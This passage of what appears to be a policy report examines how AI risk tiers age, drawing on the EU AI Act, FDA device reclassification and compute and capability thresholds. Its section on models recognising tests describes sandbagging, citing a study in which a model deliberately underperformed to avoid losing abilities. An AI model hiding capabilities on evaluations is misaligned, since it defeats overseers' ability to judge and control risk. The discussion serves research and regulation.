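Averaging only the completed cases would make the delay look too short, because it would leave out the cases still pending. It would also mean assuming that a new law was the right response in every case, which is doubtful for campaign email and for a game character that swore for less than an hour.

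Duties can take years to start even when the tier was right from the beginning. The Commission proposed in April 2021 that software for screening job applicants should be high-risk, and legislators kept that classification. The duties start in December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal. The nudification ban took much less time, partly because it is simpler to apply. It requires providers to prevent one kind of output, while providers of hiring tools need a risk management system, suitable data, records and human oversight, and are waiting for standards on most of these.

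### The problem of hindsight

All the cases in the table are there because something went wrong. The warnings that officials seem, in hindsight, to have overlooked may also have been present in thousands of systems that never hurt anyone.

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 minimal-risk systems later cause serious harm. Suppose also that the number of users grew quickly before the harm in 40 of those 50, and just as quickly in 10% of the harmless systems.

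| Invented example | Grew fast | Did not grow fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later caused serious harm | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Never caused serious harm | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |

If a regulator moved every fast-growing system to a higher tier, it would move 1,035 systems, of which only 40 (under 4%) would turn out to be harmful. The companies behind the other 995 would pay to meet stricter requirements unnecessarily. A researcher who studied only the 50 harmful systems might still call fast growth an obvious warning, because 80% of them grew fast.

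The warning is still useful because a fast-growing system in this example is about eight times as likely to cause harm as the average one. That would justify a quick look at each of the 1,035 systems, but probably not imposing the full set of high-risk duties on them.

Nobody knows the numbers in that table for real systems. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems in the EU are minimal-risk, but minimal-risk systems don't have to register, so there is no total to divide by. The 3,791 incidents also lack a total. If a type of software appears in 50 news stories, that might be because it is dangerous or because a hundred million people use it. The US inventories are better because they include uses that went well, but only two years are comparable, and the test changed between them. Medical-device regulators have kept records for much longer, so their records are a better source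 for a base rate.

### GPT-2 and ratings that were too high

Evidence about harm also fails to show when a tier is too high. Journalists report on people hurt by AI systems, but they rarely hear about a start-up that dropped a useful product because the paperwork cost too much. A review based on incidents will therefore find more reasons to raise tiers than to lower them. However, the Commission's review rejected some additions, such as self-study software, partly for lack of evidence. That software had no reported incidents.

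The best-known case of a possibly excessive rating is OpenAI's assessment of GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. When the company announced the model in February 2019, it said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse on a large scale. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model that November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

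Some researchers complained from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating GPT-2's danger to attract attention, and that secrecy made the model harder to study. The outcome seems to support them. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and no wave of fake news followed its release. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full-sized model probably isn't the reason, because two researchers had published their own copy of it in August 2019.

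Despite the good outcome, the caution may have been reasonable, because OpenAI could not have known in February how people would use the model. The kind of misuse it feared did appear later, with more capable models. In October 2026, OpenAI described Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT.

OpenAI's risk rating of GPT-2 came with a plan for revising it. OpenAI released the model in stages so that it could look for misuse before releasing each larger version, and it removed the last restriction after about nine months. This was easy because OpenAI controlled both the model and the rule. The European Commission has much less freedom to remove a use from Annex III of the EU AI Act.

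### How certain was the first classification?

Revisions are hard to count when a system had no clear tier to begin with. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI classified 106 business uses of AI under the drafts of the AI Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. Depending on how regulators settled the unclear cases, between 18% and 58% of the sample could have been high-risk. The Commission had expected 5–15% of all AI systems to be high-risk.

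The sample was not random, so it can't show that the Commission's estimate was wrong. Legislators have also changed the text since then, adding an exemption for tasks such as narrow procedural work, and the draft guidelines answer some of the questions that appliedAI could not. But many providers will be classifying their systems before a court has interpreted these rules. Some products will change tier in the next few years only because a court or regulator has clarified what the Act means.

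There are signs of the same uncertainty in North America. The US health department reported more AI uses than any other agency in 2025 but very few high-impact ones, while the Department of Veterans Affairs, which also provides health care, had the most high-impact uses. The two departments do different work, but they may also be interpreting the high-impact test differently. In Canada, an official who oversees the questionnaire told Kaye that IT departments often completed the early assessments, and that technical staff without a legal or social background may be ill-equipped for the task. A second team could score the same project differently.

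Inconsistent labeling can look like change. Up to 4% of the matched US uses gained or lost a label between 2024 and 2025. Officials would produce as many changes if they reviewed the same uses twice and gave a different answer 4% of the time, even if neither the test for a label nor the technology had changed. An agency could check how consistent its labels are by having two teams label the same inventory independently. This would take little work compared with the testing that a wrong label can require or prevent.

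## What do decades of medical-device reclassification show?

Medical devices provide the best long record of how risk classifications go out of date. US law has sorted them into risk classes since 1976, and the same classes now cover AI software that reads scans or monitors hospital patients. Regulators rarely move a type of device to another class. Most of the recent moves have been to a lower class, but some dangerous devices stayed under light rules for decades.

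### Three classes and two routes to market

Congress created the classes after a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, had injured and killed women who used it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns each type of device to one of them:

- Class I includes tongue depressors and reading glasses. General rules, such as good manufacturing practice, are enough to make these reasonably safe and effective.
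- Class II includes electrocardiographs and powered bone drills. These may also need special controls, such as patient registries or monitoring after sale.
- Class III includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. These sustain life, protect health in some other important way or could cause serious harm, and too little is known to be sure that the lighter rules would suffice.

Whether a device belongs in Class III depends on how much is known about it as well as how dangerous it is, so regulators can move it out of Class III when they have new evidence, even if the device itself hasn't changed.

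The maker of a class II device usually only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and rarely needs clinical data. A class III device normally needs full approval, which usually requires clinical studies. In 2005, the average review cost FDA about $18,200 for substantial equivalence and $870,000 for full approval, according to *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

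FDA can reclassify a type of device on its own initiative or in response to a petition, as FDA's *Reclassification* explains. For a type it has already classified, FDA needs new information and must publish a proposed order with the supporting evidence, hold an expert panel meeting and consider public comments. A type can move from class III to class II only if the evidence shows that special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective, and from class II to class III only if the evidence shows that they are not.

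### How often devices change class

Between 2013 and 2025, FDA recorded 43 device reclassifications, 33 to a lower risk class and 10 to a higher one. It recorded none in 2022 or 2023. The 10 upward moves came from about six decisions, because FDA counts each product code separately and four of the ten were kinds of blood lancet.

*Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) notes that more than 1,700 types of device were already on sale in 1976. FDA reclassified about 0.2% of that number a year, and the true rate must be lower because companies have introduced many new types since. By comparison, US agencies changed the labels of up to 4% of their AI uses in a single year, though mostly because the government had changed the test.

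The three-to-one ratio doesn't show that devices usually turn out safer than regulators expected. A new type of device starts in class III automatically, whatever its risk, so it can only move down. Companies also have a reason to petition for a lower class, since it saves them money, but injured patients seldom have the data or lawyers to petition for a higher one.

The time a change takes varies enormously:

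| Type of device | Move | Counted from | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screws for the back of the neck, US | Unclassified to III, then II | First ruling on similar screws, 1984 | 2019 | Nearly 35 years |
| Vaginal mesh for prolapse, US | II to III | Recall of an early vaginal mesh, 1999 | January 2016 | About 17 years |
| Hepatitis C tests, US | III to II | Start of FDA's work, 2018 | November 2021 | About 3 years |
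| Medical image analysers, US | III to II | FDA's proposal, June 2018 | January 2020 | 1 year 7 months |
| Non-medical brain stimulators, EU | Up to III | Request from member states, July 2022 | December 2022 | 5 months |

The table gives only a rough idea of speed because the starting points differ. Lawsuits and a lack of data delayed the reclassification of neck screws, according to *The FDA Reclassification of Cervical Pedicle and Lateral Mass Screws*. Meanwhile, surgeons used screws meant for the lower spine in patients' necks, and their results helped supply the missing evidence. *From speculation to regulation* disputes the fastest decision, arguing that the European Commission had weak evidence for moving brain stimulators to a higher risk class and that the stricter rules could hold back research.

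### Dangerous devices on the lighter route

Vaginal mesh, an implant that supports weakened pelvic tissue, shows how a tier can stay too low. In the 1990s FDA cleared an early version as equivalent to older surgical mesh. The maker recalled it three years later after many complications. Over the following decade FDA still cleared 168 submissions for similar products, most of which traced their equivalence to the recalled mesh. FDA warned doctors in 2008 and moved mesh for prolapse to class III in 2016. In 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it because they had not shown it was safe and effective enough.

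Hines and colleagues call the underlying problem "predicate creep". A new device can claim equivalence to an older one, which had itself claimed equivalence to a still older one, so the latest device may have little in common with the first. In one of their examples, FDA cleared software in 1995 that helped test for illegal drugs. In 2005, that software supported the clearance of a program for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, which in 2008 supported the clearance of a test for identifying the origin of tumours. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database, but a mistake about cancer can do far more harm than a mistake in a drug test.

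In other cases, FDA put devices in the right class but did not enforce that class's requirements. When the system began, more than 170 types of class III device were already on sale, and FDA let them use the lighter review route until it could review each type. Congress told FDA in 1990 to finish those reviews, but Hines and colleagues found that by the legal deadline in the mid-1990s, it had dealt with only 38% of the types they tracked.

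GAO followed 117 of these types from a list FDA drew up in 1994. By October 2008, FDA had moved 45 to a lower class and required full approval for 53. The other 19 could still use the lighter route, including four that FDA had identified in 1994 as an unreasonably high risk to public health. Among them were metal-on-metal hip joints, for which FDA granted 20 clearances between 2003 and 2007. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR metal hips, which surgeons had implanted in about 93,000 patients worldwide.

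According to GAO, FDA finished classifying the last 26 device types in December 2019, after missing its own 2015 target. *Medical device risk (re)classification* (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023) reports that FDA kept ten in class III, moved ten down and split six into a lower-risk and a higher-risk group. For example, FDA put pumps used during heart surgery in class II but kept pumps that temporarily support a failing heart in class III. Splitting would also suit the category "AI-enabled video games".

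Delay did not produce much better evidence. Mooghali and colleagues found that none of the 26 decisions rested on newly conducted clinical studies, even though doctors had used many of the devices for decades. They also report that the intra-aortic balloon pump had 18 recalls of the most serious kind before FDA moved some of its uses to a lower class and 69 afterwards. Those counts don't prove that the lower class was a mistake, because recalls also depend on how many pumps are in use and how carefully companies look for faults. But they suggest that a regulator waiting for evidence should arrange for someone to collect it.

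### Software that marks suspicious spots

FDA approved the first computer aid for reading mammograms in 1998 and kept such aids in class III for more than two decades. The software marks areas that might be abnormal, and a radiologist decides what they are. In June 2018 FDA proposed moving them to class II (Mulero, 2018, *CDRH Down-Classifies Some Radiological Imaging Devices*). The final order, FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), also covers aids for finding breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays.

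By then, the old class seemed inconsistent with newer decisions. FDA had put two AI products in class II in 2017 and 2018, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. QuantX helps radiologists judge whether a breast lesion is cancerous, and ContaCT alerts specialists to suspected strokes. For about two and a half years, software that helped diagnose cancer was in a lower class than software that only marked suspicious spots. The makers of the newer products had used a procedure that lets a company request a lower class for a novel device, while the older type had to wait for a formal reclassification.

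The move to a lower risk class probably corrected an out-of-date classification, but it did not establish whether the older aids were useful. Constance Lehman and colleagues found in 2015 that US radiologists read mammograms no more accurately with such aids than without them.

### Europe's Rule 11

By contrast, the EU moved much medical software into higher risk classes. Under its old device rules, most medical software was in class I, where makers certify their own products. Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products, must then assess it. A 2018 Dutch study found that 24 of 33 categories of class I software would move to a higher class under the new rules, according to *The need for action by evaluators and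 decision makers in Europe*.

The EU then kept postponing the consequences:

- The regulation was due to apply from 26 May 2020, but legislators delayed it by a year because of the pandemic.
- Software already on sale in class I that needed a higher class initially had until 26 May 2024 to comply.
- In March 2023, legislators extended that date to 31 December 2028 for makers that applied to a notified body in time and did not significantly change the product's design or purpose.

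A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions mainly to notified bodies being unable to handle the work. An app that the law moved to a higher risk class in 2017 may therefore wait more than eleven years for its first outside assessment. The condition about design changes also gives the app's maker a reason to put off major improvements.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the rule. An evaluation had found that the device regulations caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service. The new wording makes class I the default and then lists exceptions. The table shows the most generous reading of them:

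| What the software's output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats directly | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives a clinical decision | IIb | IIa | I |
| Informs a clinical decision | IIa | IIa | I |

Lawyers disagree about the effect. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the change to widen the lower classes, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above. The disagreement seems to come from one phrase, which assigns output for a condition "in a non-serious situation" to class IIa. If the phrase covers every kind of output, both class I entries in the table become class IIa, and the default applies to almost no software.

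The trade association COCIR takes the stricter reading in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), although its members would benefit from lower classes. It also warns that a company could lower its product's class by writing "inform" instead of "drive" in the description. COCIR would base the class partly on whether a health professional reviews the output, an approach the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act reject for hiring tools. Oversight reduces risk when doctors actually check the output, but a busy doctor may simply accept it.

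### Changing the boundary by guidance

FDA can also change which products it oversees without reclassifying anything. On 6 January 2026 it replaced two guidance documents, one on low-risk wellness products and one on software that supports doctors' decisions.

The wellness guidance now covers some products that estimate body measurements with non-invasive sensors, according to Jones Day (2026). In July 2025, the FDA warned WHOOP that its wristband's blood pressure feature needed authorisation. A similar feature may now count as a wellness function if its maker doesn't present it as medical. Marketing claims still matter, as JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes, so a self-help chatbot sold as a wellness tool could become a device if its maker advertised it as a treatment for depression.

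The other document covers an exemption from device rules for software whose reasoning a doctor can check independently. FDA's 2022 version generally treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software when only one option is clinically appropriate. An AI model that can't explain its advice benefits less from this change, because FDA is more likely to treat it as a device, according to Faegre Drinker.

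FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for changes that were more than minor. Moving hepatitis C tests down one class took about three years, but these documents loosened the rules for whole groups of products in a day. None of those products appears among the 43 reclassifications. The guidance isn't legally binding, so a later administration could tighten it just as quickly.

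### Approving updates in advance

Developers often want to retrain AI software after release, and a new review for every version would be slow. A developer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. A plan describes the changes the developer intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. If FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release those changes without another application.

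Suppose a hospital program analyses patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when someone becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided the new version misses no more emergencies than the old one in a set test. A retrained version that passes can be released to hospitals without another review. If the maker later finds that the program can predict instability 15 minutes in advance and wants to sell it for that purpose, the maker needs a new review, because FDA never assessed that use.

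The AI Act's rule on substantial modifications makes a similar allowance for planned changes. Both rules handle changes in the software better than changes in how and where it is used. A plan for the alarm program, for example, need not limit how many hospitals use it. The plan also works only if the maker follows its own test method honestly.

### What carries over to other AI

The history of medical-device reclassification is most relevant to AI products that resemble devices. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, has a stated purpose and an identifiable provider, and the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Predicate creep, a shortage of assessors and repeated extensions could also affect such products.

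A general chatbot has no single use that a regulator could set a test for. The developer of an open model also can't recall it the way DePuy recalled its hip implants. Many harms from AI go unreported because the people affected never learn of them.

Even injury reports for devices can miss most problems. In older testimony to Congress, also titled *Medical Devices*, GAO described a study of ten hospitals in which FDA knew of fewer than 1% of device problems. Reporting rules have changed since, but few reported AI incidents would be weak evidence that an application is in the right risk tier.

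The default tier also differs. A novel device starts in class III, so its maker has a financial reason to collect evidence that it belongs in a lower class. Under the AI Act, an unlisted use usually starts in the bottom tier, and no company gains by proving that it belongs higher. AI regulators therefore can't expect companies to supply most of the evidence for reclassification, as device makers often do. Copying the device default would be expensive, though, because FDA's stricter review cost almost 50 times as much as the lighter one, and most AI applications are probably low-risk.

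## Do compute and capability thresholds stay current longer than lists of uses?

A list of uses does not suit general chatbots, which have no single purpose. Some legislators and AI companies therefore classify the model inside the product by a measurement instead of a purpose. A compute threshold is the number of training operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications) above which extra duties apply to a model. A capability threshold is a tested level of ability, such as how much the model helps a beginner make a biological weapon. The EU's compute threshold looked outdated within about two years. Capability thresholds should last longer, but the companies that build the models run most of the tests.

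### The figures in EU and US law

Among general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties under the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). One way to estimate the total is from the hardware:

training operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of full speed × seconds of training

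For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days at 40% of full speed.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The extra duties for systemic risk then apply, including testing the model and protecting it against theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the 10^25 threshold in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

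The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, as it can with Annex III. Additions to Annex III are optional, but the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

So far that duty has had little effect. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the July 2026 Omnibus also leaves the figure unchanged. The duty is weaker than it sounds because the Commission decides when a change is "necessary".

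California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Most of its duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state legislature can change the compute threshold, but a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. New York's law, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold.

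An earlier California bill would have let a state agency update the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed the current law, which imposes lighter duties but keeps the same threshold and doesn't let an agency change it.

### How a fixed figure ages

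Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens by combining many benchmarks into one capability score and fitting a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training operations) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because each family used a single training recipe. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

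At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations would take 10^25 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^23, two years later. A developer could then match the capability of a model that had just reached the EU threshold while using only 1/36 of the threshold amount of compute.

The estimate of six is very uncertain. The three families gave results from no improvement to a fifty-fold improvement a year. An older estimate for image recognition is much lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match one well-known system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

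| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low end for language models | 10^25 |
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate for language models | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 50-fold | High end for language models | 4 × 10^21 |

The equation also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help more at large scale. In his invented example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A training run of 2.8 × 10^23 operations might therefore benefit less than the equation assumes, which would make the two-year figure too low.

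### Should the threshold go up or down?

A compute threshold has to fall as methods improve if a regulator wants to cover every model above a certain level of ability, but rise as companies spend more on training if it wants to cover only the leading models. The AI Act points towards covering only the leading models, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. By that standard, a model no better than the best of 2023 doesn't belong in the tier today, even if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold can keep such old models in the tier while leaving out efficient new ones.

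Some of this confusion comes from the law itself. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. The compute used to train notable models had been growing four- to five-fold a year, so 10^26 was a reasonable guess at where the leading models would soon be.

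Anthropic's figures suggest the guess was too high for at least one leading company. In December 2026 its chief science officer published data on how its models had improved (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" and adds that the totals include training after the first, main stage.

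A reply to that post suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more than 10^26. Even so, an EU threshold of 10^26 would not have covered some of the leading models of 2026 unless the Commission had designated them individually. California's threshold presumably doesn't cover them either. Anthropic would still have company-level duties under California's law if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but it would have to publish reports only on new models above the threshold.

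### Distillation and computation at the time of use

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gets some of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Erben and colleagues list three costs that a regulator could count when one model produces training data for another. The figures here are invented:

| What the regulator counts | Operations | Above 10^25? |
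|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| That, plus generating the data | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Both, plus training the large model | 5.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

Counting everything seems to best fit the idea of "cumulative" computation, but it would put a large share of small models in the top tier. It is also hard when the training data comes from a competitor that keeps its figures secret. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the computation in the final training run doesn't explain those models' ability.

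A model can also do better by working longer on each question. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and can check its answers. With 50 independent attempts, it succeeds 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of the time, with no increase in its training computation. This works less well when answers are hard to check, but they can be checked in mathematics and much of programming. Erben and colleagues think a threshold for developers should leave out this extra computation because it mostly happens later, when customers use the model.

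The later stages of training have also become more important. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A compute threshold can include this stage, but the same amount of computation may add more ability there than in the first stage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. A review schedule based on the earlier rate would have been too slow.

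### How many models cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with the number growing faster every year. It describes its central forecasts as closer to a minimum, because the database behind them leaves out many models. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with a range from 25 to 2,007. A range that wide is almost useless for planning a regulator's staffing.

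The current number of models above 10^25 is also uncertain. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a count of 12 notable models in April 2026, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30, also from Epoch AI. Epoch had already identified more than 30 in June 2025, so the lower figure probably covers a narrower group. All these counts depend on outsiders' estimates, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude.

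More than 30 models is near the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues expected, so the surge in models has not happened yet. But regulators have little spare capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. If the unit stayed that size until the end of 2028, there would be between three and nine models above the current threshold for each staff member, based on the forecast. Many would be older versions that need little attention, which is an argument for raising the threshold.

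### Compute as a cheap first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before anyone has tested the model. A company has to plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so weeks before training begins, it knows roughly how much compute it will use. An inspector can check this figure against the company's chips and electricity use without seeing the model's design. A threshold of 10^25 operations also exempts most small developers, because few can afford that much compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that it costs about $7 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

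Defenders of the compute threshold treat it as a filter and accept that it is a poor measure of risk. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it individually. This works as long as somebody notices the model. Its developer has no duty to announce that it is unusually capable for its size, so the Commission would have to learn this from its own tests or from an alert by the scientific panel.

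The alternatives have problems of their own:

- Regulators can run benchmarks only after training, and a company can train its model to do badly on them.
- A limit on training costs ages even faster. Computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so with a six-fold gain in efficiency, a capability that cost $7 million would cost about $107,000 two years later.
- The number of users would account for reach, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes. However, a company learns that number only after release.

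Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training, is a newer candidate for setting thresholds. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree not to push loss below certain levels until they can monitor their models better. Loss reflects improvements in method that a count of operations misses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

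Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so limiting loss would push companies towards that stage of training. A company could also manipulate loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model could avoid the letter "Z", which would make it look bad at predicting ordinary text. They still consider loss harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

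### When a test result raises the safeguards

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a company first names the abilities that would create intolerable risk without better safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. It then tests each model for those abilities. In one kind of test, beginners work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the company compares their success rates.

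The leading companies have all had models reach such a level or come close to it:

| Date | Company and model | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | First use of its ASL-3 safeguards, with filters and stronger protection against theft |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry | Extra safeguards against biological misuse |
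| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons | Further testing and precautions |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity | Extra monitoring and access controls |

Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the stricter safeguards without proof that its model had crossed the threshold, because it could not rule that out. This resembles the FDA's default for novel medical devices.

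These changes were fast. Anthropic announced its new safeguards on the day it released Claude Opus 4, whereas a delegated act normally takes at least three months to enter into force after the Commission adopts it. A capability threshold also covers a distilled or unusually efficient model, as long as the company tests it. An upgrade that leaves a product's name and purpose the same can change its classification under a capability threshold, but usually not under a list of uses.

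Capability thresholds can still go out of date, because the result depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose 20% of beginners complete a simulated task with an internet search and 50% complete it with a new model, a gain of 30 percentage points. A year later, the comparison group is allowed to use that model and scores 50%, while beginners using a newer model score 60%. The measured gain has shrunk to 10 points, even though beginners are more dangerous than before. Any framework that measures how much a model adds therefore has to specify what the comparison group can use.

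### Companies that mark their own work

The company that develops a model also writes the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean, and it loses money if the release is late. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with that decision but thought the process behind it was "breaking down". Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy for the model, so it relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own employees to rule out a higher level. Independent testers have similar difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

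Outside review helps only if the reviewers can see the evidence. The evaluator METR checked part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on evidence that isn't public, so other researchers can't repeat the check. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. This would be an improvement, although Anthropic would still decide whom to invite.

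A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. A threshold that companies drop under competitive pressure is least reliable when the models are most dangerous, though both companies can reasonably argue that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. California's law partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and explain any important change within 30 days, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

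### Models that recognise a test

A capability test measures what a model does during the test, which may not be the best it can do. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

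Recognising a test does no harm by itself, but a model could use that knowledge to hide an ability. Suppose a company adds safeguards when a model completes 60% of certain dangerous tasks. A model that can complete 70% of them, but recognises three in ten as tests and fails those on purpose, would score 49%.

In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse on arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The researchers designed the test to provoke this, so it doesn't show that a model has escaped safeguards this way at a real release. But it does give regulators a reason to keep a measure such as training computation, which a model can't influence by answering badly.

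### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments attach the main duties to the company rather than to each model. These duties could apply once a company's spending on AI research and development passes a set level. The company would then have to manage risk across everything it builds, including models it uses internally and never releases. It could not avoid these duties by keeping one model just below 10^26 operations or distilling it from another. Regulators would also have far less to track, since a handful of companies build most of the leading models.

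A company's size is also an imperfect sign of danger. A small company could distil a dangerous model, or publish one that others improve, without reaching the spending limit. The limit would also need updating as computation gets cheaper, although a company's budget is easier to audit than a model's abilities. California's law already combines a compute threshold with a test of company size. It measures size by revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that has trained a model above 10^26 operations but sells almost nothing would escape most of the law's duties.

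## Which review mechanisms could catch a change before harm does?

Lists of uses, compute thresholds and capability thresholds all go out of date, so every scheme needs review triggers. These are dates or events that require someone to reassess a classification. The AI Act relies mainly on dates, and regulators in other fields have a poor record of meeting their review dates. A change in the product, a report of harm, a test result or a forecast can also trigger a review.

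### Reviews on a fixed date

In a fixed-date review, the law requires officials to gather evidence at set intervals and decide whether the rule still fits. Nobody has to notice a problem first, so the review can catch slow changes that no single event reveals.

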